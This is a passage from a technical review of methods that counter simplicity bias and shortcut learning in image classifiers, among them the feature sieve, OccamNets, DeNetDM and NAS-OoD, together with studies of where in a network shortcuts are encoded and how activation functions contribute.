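- Position: $A$ can sit after the first, second or third module. Further up, it can find more complex features, and the erasure affects more of the network.
- Depth: $A$ can have a depth of 1 to 9. A deeper auxiliary network can also find more complex features.
- Forgetting weight: this multiplies $\mathcal{L}_f$ and ranges from 0.1 to 100, while the weight on the main loss is fixed at 10.
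- Interval: $\mathcal{F}$ ranges from 10 to 90 batches.

A fifth setting weights the auxiliary network's own loss. A search picked the values that did best on a validation set, which is data held out from training for this purpose.

| Dataset | Position | Depth | Forgetting weight | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, validation images from the training set | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 70 |
| BAR, validation images from the test set | 2 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
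| CelebA | 2 | 2 | 15 | 50 |
| NICO (animals) | 1 | 2 | 75 | 70 |
| ImageNet-9 (objects) | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 70 |

The chosen values vary a lot, so a setting that suits one dataset is a poor guide to the next. The ImageNet-9 row also fits the explanation of the method poorly. There, $A$ sits after the third module and is at least as deep as the single module left above it. It can probably extract most of what the upper layers can, so it no longer picks out simple features specifically. With one erasure every 70 batches, the sieve may work more as a repeated disturbance than as a filter.

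### Controlled tests on digits and photographs

Tiwari and Shenoy first tested the sieve on two datasets in which two features each predict the label perfectly. One was MNIST-CIFAR. The other was a third version of Colored MNIST that contains only zeros and ones, with all digits of one class colored red and all digits of the other colored green.

They ran the search twice on each dataset. In one run, they scrambled the simple feature in the validation images, which favours settings that make the network use the complex feature. In the other, they scrambled the complex feature. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

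| Dataset, and the feature that validation favoured | Sieve, simple feature scrambled | Sieve, complex feature scrambled | Ordinary training, simple feature scrambled | Ordinary training, complex feature scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, digit | 99.5 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 92.2 |
| Colored MNIST, colour | 52.4 | 99.6 | 49.2 | 96.3 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | 62.4 | 48.9 | 58.1 | 100 |
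| MNIST-CIFAR, digit | 47.2 | 99.8 | 49.2 | 100 |

On Colored MNIST, the sieve raised accuracy on images with scrambled colour from 57.0% to 99.5%, so the network had switched almost completely from using colour to using shape.

On MNIST-CIFAR, the feature sieve erased the simple feature, the digit, but this alone did little to make the network learn the complex one, the photograph. With the photographs scrambled, the sieve lowered accuracy from 100% to 48.9%, so the network no longer got anything useful from the digit. With the digits scrambled, it raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 62.4%, whereas Shah and colleagues' network reached 95.4% when it saw only the photographs. If the network really ignored the digit, it would also score only about 62% on intact images, which ordinary training classifies almost perfectly.

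Even the four-point gain is uncertain, because it is slightly smaller than the 4.6-point standard deviation across the sieve's five runs. The baseline of 58.14 may also be a copying error, since the original table gives it for both datasets, along with the same 49.20 ± 2.60 when validation favoured the simple feature. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) used a similar set of digits paired with cars and trucks. Its baseline, which learned features without labels and had no erasing mechanism, scored 64% with the digits scrambled, slightly above the sieve's 62%, though the training set-ups differ.

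The results on the two datasets probably differed so much because one dataset's complex features are more complex than the other's. A network can easily tell a zero from a one once colour is gone, but it needs many layers and many training steps to tell a car from a truck. A partly learned photograph feature may already help $A$ to predict the label, and the forgetting loss would then erase it along with the digit. Tiwari and Shenoy did not test this explanation, and too little training could have had the same effect.

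Their decodability plots look more encouraging. With ordinary training, a classifier could decode the photograph's class to some extent from the early layers, but less well from the later ones, where the digit dominated. With the sieve, the digit became harder to decode from the early layers, and the photograph became easier to decode from the later ones. Tiwari and Shenoy conclude that removing the simple feature directly overcomes simplicity bias.

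The plots and the 62% accuracy are compatible, because the photograph could be decodable from the later layers but have little weight in the output. In that case, refitting the last layer on images with scrambled digits would raise accuracy well above 62%, but the experiments did not include this test. The two results may also come from different networks, since the plots are from a ResNet-50 and the experiments are described as using a ResNet-18 throughout.

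### Results on real photographs

For real photographs, Tiwari and Shenoy started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They used BAR, CelebA, and three datasets not yet discussed in this report.

- NICO contains photographs of ten kinds of animals in ten contexts, such as on grass or on snow. For each animal, the training set covers seven contexts, and the validation and test sets add three more.
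- ImageNet-9 is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, in which texture is strongly correlated with the class.
- ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that networks trained on ImageNet misclassify. Tiwari and Shenoy used it only to test networks trained on ImageNet-9.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Best rival method | Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, validation images from the training set | 35.3 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
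| BAR, validation images from the test set | 51.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 |
| CelebA, average over the four groups | 70.3 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| CelebA, conflicting examples | 52.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| NICO | 75.9 | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 | 36.0 | 40.0 |

The sieve improves greatly on ordinary training on every dataset, but most of its leads over other methods are small. On BAR, with validation images from the training set, it is 1.4 points ahead of an ensemble method, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. On CelebA, the best competing methods used gender labels in training. Among methods that did not, the sieve and the next best score almost the same. On NICO, a method that searches for a better architecture beats the sieve. Tiwari and Shenoy exclude that method as an unfair comparison, and the sieve is one point ahead of the next best.

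The CelebA figures are also not comparable with the worst-group accuracies in the last-layer retraining papers, because the conflicting examples here include dark-haired women as well as blond men, and the women are much easier to classify. In the appendix to *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), for example, one baseline scored 66.8% on conflicting examples but 38.5% on the worst group.

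A more serious problem is that most of the figures for ordinary training were almost certainly copied from earlier papers, since they match to the last decimal, including the standard deviations. The 24.9% on ImageNet-A, for example, is the result in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), whose training details mention no pretrained weights. The best rival, the committee method of Kim and colleagues, started from random weights on this benchmark and trained on only the 54,600 training images of ImageNet-9, whereas the sieve's network had already been trained on over a million ImageNet photographs.

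Some of the 15-point gain on ImageNet-A, and perhaps all of the four-point lead over the best rival, could therefore come from pretraining. Smaller choices also affect scores. In the appendix to *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, changing only the optimiser raised that method's ImageNet-A score from 31.2% to 32.9%. A fair test of the sieve would compare it with ordinary training from the same starting weights.

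On CelebA, gender was easier to decode than hair colour after ordinary training. The sieve made gender harder to decode, mostly in the upper layers, and hair colour easier. Tiwari and Shenoy also produced heat maps of the image regions that mattered most to the prediction. For six images from BAR and NICO, the sieve's maps centre on the person or animal, while those for ordinary training often highlight the background. The maps illustrate the intended effect, but six images are too few to show how common it is.

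### How much depends on the validation set

Tiwari and Shenoy emphasise that the sieve needs no prior knowledge of which features are spurious. This is true of the training loss, which contains no group labels or description of the shortcut, but that knowledge can still enter through the validation set used to choose the settings.

The controlled tests show how strong this influence is. With the same training images and method, the network learned to use shape when the validation images had scrambled colours, and colour when they had scrambled digits. Somebody had to know what the shortcut was to scramble it. Tiwari and Shenoy present this control as an advantage, since in practice people may be able to check a small validation set but not relabel all of the training data. That is a reasonable use for the method, but there the sieve competes directly with last-layer retraining, which also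 needs a small set of carefully chosen examples, takes much less compute, and is missing from the published comparisons.

The validation sets for real photographs contain similar information. On CelebA, the search maximised accuracy averaged over the four groups, which requires gender labels for the validation images. On NICO, the validation set includes the same kind of unfamiliar contexts as the test set.

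BAR allows a more direct check because it has no validation set. Nam and colleagues divided its photographs into 1,941 for training, which all show an action in its usual place, and 654 for testing, which show it elsewhere. Tiwari and Shenoy ran the sieve once with a fifth of the test images (about 130) as the validation set, and once with a fifth of the training images. Accuracy was 72.1% with the test images and 65.8% with the training images. So about six points depended on using images from the test distribution for validation, even though the network never trained on them.

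For ordinary training, the same table lists 51.9% with validation images from the test set and 35.3% without. This 17-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a validation set, because the two figures come from different experiments. Nam and colleagues originally reported the 51.9%; they started from pretrained weights and mention no validation set in their training details. The 35.3% comes from later work that put 1% conflicting examples into the training set.

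Tiwari and Shenoy respond to the worry about validation by reporting that the sieve gains 30 points over ordinary training even when all validation images come from the training set. This is a good argument in principle, because the place always agrees with the action in those images, so accuracy on them can't steer the search toward either one. The sieve also beat the committee method, which scored 62.0%, although Kim and colleagues chose their settings for BAR by accuracy on conflicting examples.

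The size of the gain is much less certain, because the 35.3% baseline is very low. Compared with the 51.9% from the same kind of pretrained network, the gain is 14 points. Ordinary training reached 68.0% in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, which is above the sieve's 65.8%, though 1% of the training images there were conflicting examples. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) also reports better results from ordinary training on BAR than earlier papers had found.

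Starting weights may explain part of this variation. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) used ImageNet weights for BAR because its training set is so small, but random weights for Waterbirds. BAR has fewer than 2,000 training images, so a network's accuracy on it probably depends heavily on pretraining.

Tiwari and Shenoy also argue that the sieve should never do worse than ordinary training, because the search includes the option of no forgetting. In the published ranges, the forgetting weight is never below 0.1 and the interval never above 90 batches, so the search does not quite include that option. More importantly, the guarantee covers only validation accuracy. If the simple feature is spurious but still predicts the label in the validation set, the search could select weak forgetting and leave the shortcut in place.

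The ImageNet-A result is the best evidence that the sieve can work without hints about the test data. The search used only validation images from ImageNet-9, which come from the same distribution as its training images, and the test images were very different. But ImageNet-A is also the benchmark where pretraining most clearly confounds the comparison.

### Later work and the search for shortcuts in early layers

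Several later studies support the assumption that early layers reveal a shortcut. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) applies it to distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". A simple classifier makes predictions from an early layer of the student, and examples it gets confidently wrong receive more weight in the student's training. Unlike the feature sieve, this method erases nothing. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy tended to fall as the classifier moved to deeper layers. Tiwari and Shenoy report better worst-group accuracy on all four datasets they tried, two of which were text datasets.

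*Debiasify* (2024) also works on a shallow layer, training it towards the more predictive features from deeper layers. In its preliminary measurements on CelebA, gender was generally easier to decode from shallow layers than from deep ones, which fits the sieve's first assumption. This doesn't show that erasing a feature from those layers makes the network learn a better one, and the MNIST-CIFAR result suggests that this second step is harder.

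*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) compared shortcuts spread over a whole medical image with shortcuts confined to one area, and found that the two kinds appear differently across a network's layers. A sieve attached at a single point may therefore catch one kind and miss the other, and a dataset may well contain both. Hospital data also contains shortcuts that nobody added deliberately. For example, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung were taken after treatment, so a network can learn to detect the chest drain instead of the disease.

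Boland and colleagues address this by guiding the network at several layers. They first train a teacher on a small, balanced set of images without the shortcut. The student then trains on the full, biased dataset while matching the teacher's class probabilities at those layers and at the output. In many of their tests, the student did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data. Their method gives the student something to learn at each of these layers, whereas the sieve only penalises the features it finds, and the network has to learn a replacement without guidance. However, their method requires somebody to assemble the balanced images.

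The sieve itself has had little follow-up. Joshi, Shah and Verma (2025) propose a modified version in the workshop paper *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, along with two other techniques, one penalising correlations between neurons and one building new features through self-supervised augmentation. They tested these on their own dataset, so their results cannot confirm the original gains on BAR, CelebA, NICO or ImageNet-A. No independent group appears to have published a replication of those gains.

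## Changing how deep the network is: OccamNets, DeNetDM and architecture search

The feature sieve changes what a network's early layers learn but keeps the network's design. Other methods change the design, and two of them are based on conflicting ideas about depth. OccamNets use as few layers as possible for each image. DeNetDM trains a deep network and a shallow one together, on the assumption that the deep one will absorb the shortcut. A third method, NAS-OoD, searches for a design automatically, with no assumption about depth.

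### OccamNets: few layers and few places

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) observe in *OccamNets* that an ordinary network puts every image through all its layers and uses every part of the picture, even when much less would be enough. They add an exit after each of the four modules of a ResNet-18. Each exit is a small classifier that scores the classes at each location in the image and averages these scores into a prediction. A gate estimates the probability that the exit's prediction is correct, and the image leaves the network at the first exit where this probability is at least 50%.

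Several additions to the loss produce this behaviour.

- The exit after the first module learns to be biased on purpose. Training multiplies each example's loss by $p^3$, where $p$ is the probability that the exit already gives to the correct class. The weight is 0.73 at $p = 0.9$ but 0.008 at $p = 0.2$, so this exit concentrates on what it finds easy. The finished network never predicts from it.
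- Each later exit weights an example by $1.1 - g$, where $g$ is the previous gate's estimate. An example that the previous exit probably gets wrong can count eleven times as much as one it gets right.
- A location penalty applies wherever the correct class scores below its average for that image. It pushes the scores there towards equal probability for every class, so only a few places can influence the prediction.
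- Each gate learns from whether its exit was right. A network that fits every training image would teach its gates to let everything out, so the gate targets stop updating once an exit reaches a set training accuracy.

OccamNets are designed to counter simplicity bias by favouring simplicity in a different sense. Simplicity bias is a preference for features that are easy to compute, whereas Shrestha and colleagues call a prediction simple if it uses little of the network and the image. Their main test, Biased MNIST, places a digit in one cell of a five-by-five grid and adds six spurious features: the digit's size and colour, the background texture and its colour, and the letters in other cells and their colour. Each agrees with the label in 95% of training images. In their sense, the most complex solution uses all six, while a simple one uses only the digit's shape.

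The weakness is that a network could also use only the digit's colour, which would be just as simple. An ordinary ResNet-18 was 11 points more accurate on images where the letters agreed with the label than on images where they did not. The OccamNet had no such gap, but it reduced the gap for the digit's own colour only from 46 points to 35, and for its size from 56 to 33. Limiting the number of places removes a shortcut elsewhere in the picture, but it can't remove one on the object itself. On MNIST-CIFAR, an OccamNet would probably exit early and look only at the digit.

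The other two datasets are BAR and COCO-on-Places, which consists of cut-out objects pasted onto photographs of places. The strongest competing method, predictive group invariance, trains a network to make similar predictions for the common and rare groups within each class.

| Test accuracy (%) | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 36.8 | 35.6 | 51.3 |
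| ResNet-18, predictive group invariance | 48.6 | 42.7 | 53.6 |
| OccamNet | 65.0 | 43.4 | 52.6 |
| OccamNet with a single exit at the end | 35.9 | 35.0 | not tested |
| OccamNet without the location penalty | 48.2 | 37.1 | not tested |
| OccamNet with equal weights for all examples | 66.3 | 40.8 | not tested |

The OccamNet used no group labels in training, whereas predictive group invariance used them on the first two datasets and inferred the groups on BAR. However, Shrestha and colleagues chose the settings for the first two datasets using validation images that lacked the correlations in the training data. The 1.3-point gain on BAR is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.9.

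The lower rows show that the method needs both the exits and the location penalty, but hardly needs the reweighting. The gains are also larger on datasets where more images exit early. On Biased MNIST, 87% of images left before the last exit, compared with 50% on COCO-on-Places and 44% on BAR. With only three datasets this may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the method helps most where the core feature needs little depth. On ordinary data, the method is slightly less accurate than a ResNet-18. On 100 ImageNet classes, the correct class was among its top five predictions 92.1% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the ResNet-18.

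### DeNetDM: a deep branch to absorb the shortcut

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024), in *DeNetDM*, train two networks, or branches, as one. Each turns the image $x$ into a list of features, and a shared linear classifier $f$ makes the prediction from their sum:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(\phi_{\text{deep}}(x) + \phi_{\text{shallow}}(x))\big).$$

This is a version of a product of experts, which multiplies the class probabilities from two models and rescales them to add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to adding the models' scores and, because $f$ is linear, to adding their features. The loss depends only on the combined prediction, so gradient starvation helps the method. Once one branch confidently classifies the agreeing examples from their colour, most of the remaining gradient comes from conflicting examples, which the other branch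 can help classify by learning the shape.

The difference in depth is meant to determine which branch learns which feature, since the formula does not. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues measured decodability in untrained networks of three, four and five layers on Colored MNIST. The digit's shape and colour both became harder to decode as depth increased, but the effect was stronger for shape. Early in ordinary training, colour quickly became easy to decode at every depth tested, while shape was easier to decode from the three-layer network than from the five-layer one. The deep branch therefore starts with a relative advantage in colour.

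The trained branches split as expected. These figures are for training data with 1% conflicting examples. Nam and colleagues also used these visually corrupted CIFAR-10 images of objects.

| Accuracy (%) of each branch alone | Conflicting examples | Agreeing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 5-layer branch | 1.9 | 99.9 |
| Colored MNIST, 3-layer branch | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 branch | 3.0 | 99.3 |
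| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 3-layer convolutional branch | 38.5 | 76.7 |

With two five-layer branches, accuracy on conflicting examples averaged 45% for one branch and 17% for the other, with a standard deviation of 22 points for the better one. The features still separated to some degree, but which branch learned the shape varied from run to run. The deep branch also took the shortcut whether it had more parameters than the shallow one or fewer, so size does not explain the split. (The paper's related-work section once gives the roles the other way round, with the shallow branch capturing the bias, but its experiments leave no doubt.)

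The theory is much less convincing than the experiments. It defines a feature's rank $r$ as the number of dimensions the feature takes up, and builds on earlier findings that deeper layers have fewer effective dimensions. Suppose colour needs $K$ dimensions and shape somewhat more. A layer with $3K$ dimensions can hold both, but one with $K$ can hold only colour. If both features predict the label equally well, the theorem gives an upper bound of order $\rho_d\, r^{-d}$ on the probability that a feature survives to depth $d$, where $\rho_d$ is the effective number of dimensions at that depth.

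The published proof does not establish this rate. Its key step compares the survival probabilities of two features whose ranks differ by one and gets the ratio $(1 + 1/r)^d$, which is always greater than 1, but the next line treats this ratio as shrinking like $r^{-d}$. The ranks of colour and shape are also assumed, based on how much information each feature contains. The theorem is best read as a plausible explanation of the experimental results.

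A shallow branch may be too weak to learn a complex core feature well, so a second stage trains a final network of any design. This network trains alongside the frozen deep branch, which again captures the shortcut, and also learns to match the shallow branch's predictions (distillation). The second stage improved accuracy on conflicting examples only slightly, from 37.4% for the shallow branch to 39.5% for the final network on corrupted CIFAR-10, and from 83.3% to 84.4% on Colored MNIST.

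| Accuracy (%), with the share of conflicting training examples | Ordinary training | Best rival without group labels | DeNetDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 35.3 | 63.5 | 74.7 |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 77.6 | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.1 | 34.6 | 38.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 30.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| BAR, 1% | 57.7 | 70.9 | 73.8 |
| BAR, 5% | 68.6 | 74.3 | 79.6 |
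| CelebA, dark-haired women only | 47.0 | 76.8 | 81.0 |

The largest gains come where conflicting examples are rarest. The CelebA row cannot be compared with the usual worst-group accuracy, which is measured on blond men. On CivilComments, with almost no tuning, worst-group accuracy was 68.3%, against 58.6% for ordinary training and 70.3% for the best competing method.

Training uses no group labels, but Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tuned the branches extensively on a small, unbiased validation set with the spurious feature annotated in every image. Such a set could also be used to retrain the last layer, but they do not report a comparison with that approach. They acknowledge that their method may depend on delicate tuning and may not scale to data with several shortcuts.

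### NAS-OoD: searching for the design

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's building blocks. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-OoD*, start with one large network that contains every candidate operation at every connection, each with an adjustable weight. Training gradually shifts these weights towards the operations that lower the validation loss. Ordinary searches validate on held-out training images, which contain the same shortcuts as the rest. NAS-OoD validates on artificial images from a generator $G$ that tries to make the network fail:

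$$\min_{\alpha}\max_{G}\ \ell_{\text{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha, G(x, \tilde k)\big), \qquad \omega^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\omega}\ \ell_{\text{train}}(\omega, \alpha, x).$$

$\alpha$ stands for the weights on the operations, $\omega$ for the network's ordinary weights and $\tilde k$ for an invented domain. In practice, the method takes one small step on each part in turn. Two further losses keep the generator from destroying the image. One requires a separate classifier to still recognise the original class, and the other requires the generator to be able to turn its output back into the original image. The generated images differ from the originals mainly in background, texture and colour.

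On NICO's animal photographs, NAS-OoD reached 88.7% with 3.25 million weights, compared with 86.2% for Tiwari and Shenoy's feature sieve on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million. NAS-OoD uses domain labels to train its generator. The feature sieve used no context labels, but its network started from ImageNet weights.

The NAS-OoD experiments suggest that the out-of-distribution criterion accounts for only a small part of the result. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 75.9%. Designs drawn at random from the same search space scored about 80%, and the best of three standard search methods scored 86.7%, slightly above the sieve. The generated images therefore added about two points. On NICO's vehicle photographs, they added one point, for a final score of 81.6%.

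The search favored more dilated convolutions, which cover a wider area of the image with the same number of weights, and more skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. It did not settle on a particular depth. Bai and colleagues suggest that a wider view helps a network learn shape rather than texture, but they did not test this. The designs are also not robust everywhere. The one found using vehicle images scored 90.7% on a fingerprint dataset with unfamiliar sensors, while an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 93.1%.

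### Where in the network a shortcut sits

Methods that act on particular layers depend on knowing which layers encode the shortcut. Tiwari and Shenoy assumed that simple features appear in early layers, though they warned that the simple, spurious and early features are not always the same. LaBonte and Muthukumar are more critical, calling it a "tenuous" assumption that spurious features have simpler representations or that networks learn them faster, even though their own theorem describes a case where a network learns the shortcut first.

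Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) ran the most direct test in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They compared networks trained on clean data, where the spurious feature does not predict the label, with networks trained on skewed data, where it nearly always does. They then trained hybrids, in which some blocks of layers learned from clean data and the others from skewed data. All versions started from the same weights and trained in parallel, so only the data differed.

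The hybrids separate two kinds of harm. *Encoding* is the part of the extra error that disappears when the early blocks come from the clean network and the later blocks still train on skewed data. *Forgetting* is the part that remains when the early blocks come from the skewed network and the later blocks train on clean data. Adding one block at a time shows how much each block contributes. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, encoding was distributed across the blocks as follows:

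| Share of encoding (%) | First layer | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit stamped on CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Background, Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Gender, CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the core one. The encoding does happen in shallower layers than the forgetting, but it can still happen late in the network. Even for the stamped digit, about 60% of the encoding took place in the second half of this network, and for gender about 94%. In a small vision transformer, 80% of the encoding of the digit took place in the first two of the four middle blocks. Where a shortcut is encoded therefore depends on both the shortcut and the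 network.

This is hard to reconcile with the feature sieve's results on CelebA. Its search attached the auxiliary network after the second module, so the erasure changed only layers that account for about 7% of the encoding of gender in these experiments. The sieve still raised accuracy, and *Debiasify* found gender easier to decode from shallow layers than from deep ones. Gender may well be decodable from early layers while later layers build the representation of it that the classifier relies on. If so, decodability is a poor guide to where to intervene.

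Between 67% and 88% of the forgetting happened in the last layer, across all four architectures and the three shortcuts in the table. Training only that layer on clean data would therefore remove most of the extra error, which fits the success of last-layer retraining. These networks also started from ImageNet weights, so the same caveat about pretraining applies.

### Whether extra depth helps or hurts

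OccamNets and DeNetDM treat opposite depths as biased, and much of this difference comes from their training methods. An OccamNet never predicts from its shallowest exit, which is biased because that exit's loss favors easy examples. DeNetDM discards its deepest branch, which learns the shortcut while competing with a shallow one. Neither result shows that a deep network trained alone relies on shortcuts more than a shallow one trained alone.

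Tsoy and Konstantinov's error rates allow a rough comparison of separately trained networks of different depths. With the stamped digit, the 11-layer VGG-11 had an error of 52.4% on clean test images, while the 18-layer ResNet had 25.3%. On Waterbirds, their errors were 25.3% and 18.2%. The shallower network did worse in both cases, which is the opposite of what DeNetDM's theory suggests. On CelebA, however, all four architectures had errors of 19% to 21%. VGG-11 is also an older design and was less accurate without any shortcut, so depth is only one possible explanation.

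How much depth helps also depends on the task. Three layers are enough to recognise a digit, so a deeper network has little advantage in learning the core feature on Colored MNIST. Recognising objects is harder, and DeNetDM's shallow branch classified only 38.5% of conflicting images correctly on that task. Hermann and Lampinen's parity feature needed several layers, so a network that is too shallow could not learn it however it was trained.

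Even within DeNetDM, the effect of depth is irregular. On Colored MNIST, pairing a three-layer network with one of four, five or seven layers gave 72%, 80% and 87% accuracy on conflicting examples, which suggests that a larger difference in depth helps. But pairing six layers with seven gave 80%, and six with eight only 70%. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the object could be decoded early in training with 24.3% accuracy from a ResNet-32, 18.7% from a ResNet-8 and 12.9% from a ResNet-50, where guessing gives 10%. When paired with the ResNet-50, the ResNet-32 also classified 30.9% of conflicting images correctly, compared with 20.3% for the ResNet-8.

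Part of the reason may be that these comparisons change more than depth. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) gives an example of how much the type of network matters. Only two of the data's many dimensions are informative, and in those two the classes form one circle inside another. A fully connected network with a single hidden layer learns to separate the classes however the plane of the circles is oriented. A ResNet-18 usually fails when the orientation is random.

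To explain this, they look at the directions in which a network's output is sensitive to its input before training, averaged over random starting weights:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\big].$$

In a ResNet, this sensitivity covers only some directions. Movahedi and colleagues propose that training can change the curvature of the network's function only along those directions. When one axis of the circles lay outside those directions, the ResNet fitted the training examples using noise and failed on new ones. The experiment shows that a feature can be easy for a small network to learn and nearly impossible for a much deeper one, so the relative complexity of two features may depend on the architecture. It does not directly test reliance on shortcuts, because the data contain none.

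Tsoy and Konstantinov similarly conclude that interventions on particular layers need to suit the dataset and the architecture. Their measurements partly predicted which blocks to freeze or train at a different speed, but required clean training data. The right depth for an exit or a branch must also be found by trial. To find it, both OccamNets and DeNetDM used validation images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

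## Changing the activation function

A network's activation function is the nonlinear step inside each unit. Without it, any stack of layers would amount to a single linear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argued in *Neural Redshift* that simplicity bias comes largely from ReLU and a few other components, and that it is present before training begins.

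### Simple functions before any training

Their evidence comes from networks with random weights. They fed each network a regular grid of two-dimensional inputs and measured how complicated the pattern of outputs was. One measure writes the pattern as a sum of waves and takes their average frequency,

$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)},$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. A gentle slope gets a low score and a fine checkerboard a high one. Two other measures, based on polynomials and on how well the outputs compress, gave closely matching results.

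Almost every random ReLU network computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. When tanh (an S-shaped curve), a bell curve or a sine wave replaced ReLU, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Part of the reason is that multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and bias by a positive $c$ stretches its output without changing the shape, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. But $\tanh(cz)$ approaches a sudden step as $c$ grows, and layers of steps can produce many abrupt changes.

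Like ReLU, skip connections and layer normalisation (which rescales the activity within a layer) lowered complexity, while multiplying units' outputs together raised it and width had no effect. Yang and Salman (2019) had already reached a similar conclusion from the theory of very wide networks in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*. The bias toward simple functions roughly holds for ReLU, but in networks with S-shaped activation functions, large weights and enough depth can make it arbitrarily weak.

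To find out whether this affects trained networks, Teney and colleagues placed a band of colour next to each handwritten digit. The label was a number proportional to both the digit's value and the colour's intensity, so either feature was enough to predict it. They then multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ makes tanh, bell-curve and sine networks more complex. With a small $\alpha$, the networks learned the colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit was best at an intermediate value and fell beyond it, so raising complexity helps only up to the level required for the desired feature.

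### What gradient descent and the data contribute

The experiments on random networks show that architecture can produce a simplicity bias by itself. Gradient descent may still contribute, and Teney and colleagues say that their results don't invalidate earlier work on its biases. As evidence against a large role for gradient descent, they cite a study that drew random networks until some fit the training data, and found that these did about as well on new data as trained networks. That evidence has since weakened.

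*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced that result to poor starting weights. With the original starting weights and 16 training images of zeros and sevens, trained networks scored 83.6% on new images and randomly drawn networks scored 82.8%. The weights were so large that training nearly stopped once a network fitted the data. With standard starting weights, trained networks reached 96.3%, while randomly drawn networks did not improve. Making the networks wider helped only the trained ones. Making them deeper hurt both kinds in much the same way, so the effect of depth seems to come from the architecture.

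Architecture contributes to shortcut bias in tanh networks as well as ReLU networks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used generated data with one core feature and one shortcut, whose signal was up to 64 times as strong. It compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier. Linear networks relied on the shortcut only slightly more than that classifier did, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias. Adding depth to ReLU networks increased the bias.

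But a linear model can also rely on a shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* by Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was a core feature that always matched the label, another was a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly, but scored below 40% on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

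Puli and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent tending towards the maximum-margin solution, which in their setting uses the large shortcut for most examples and memorises the exceptions by their noise. The data of Hermann and colleagues contained only the two features, mixed into 100 coordinates, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise examples, which probably explains the different results.

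Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, add a cause that lies in the data. They analysed a linear network trained with squared error on clusters of examples. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the size of the network's weight on the direction of cluster $k$ is

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k m_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ the distance of its centre from the origin and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with $m_k = 1$, one holding 90% of the examples and the other 10%. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, but with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ they are 0.99 and 0.91. The larger cluster dominates only if the examples within clusters vary a good deal, as real images do. Lim and colleagues found that this preference can persist under spectral decoupling, so large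 margins can't be the whole explanation.

The activation function is therefore one influence among several. Shah and colleagues had also tried changing it on their artificial data, without success. But they tested only existing functions, and one designed for the task might do better.

### Learning the function from data

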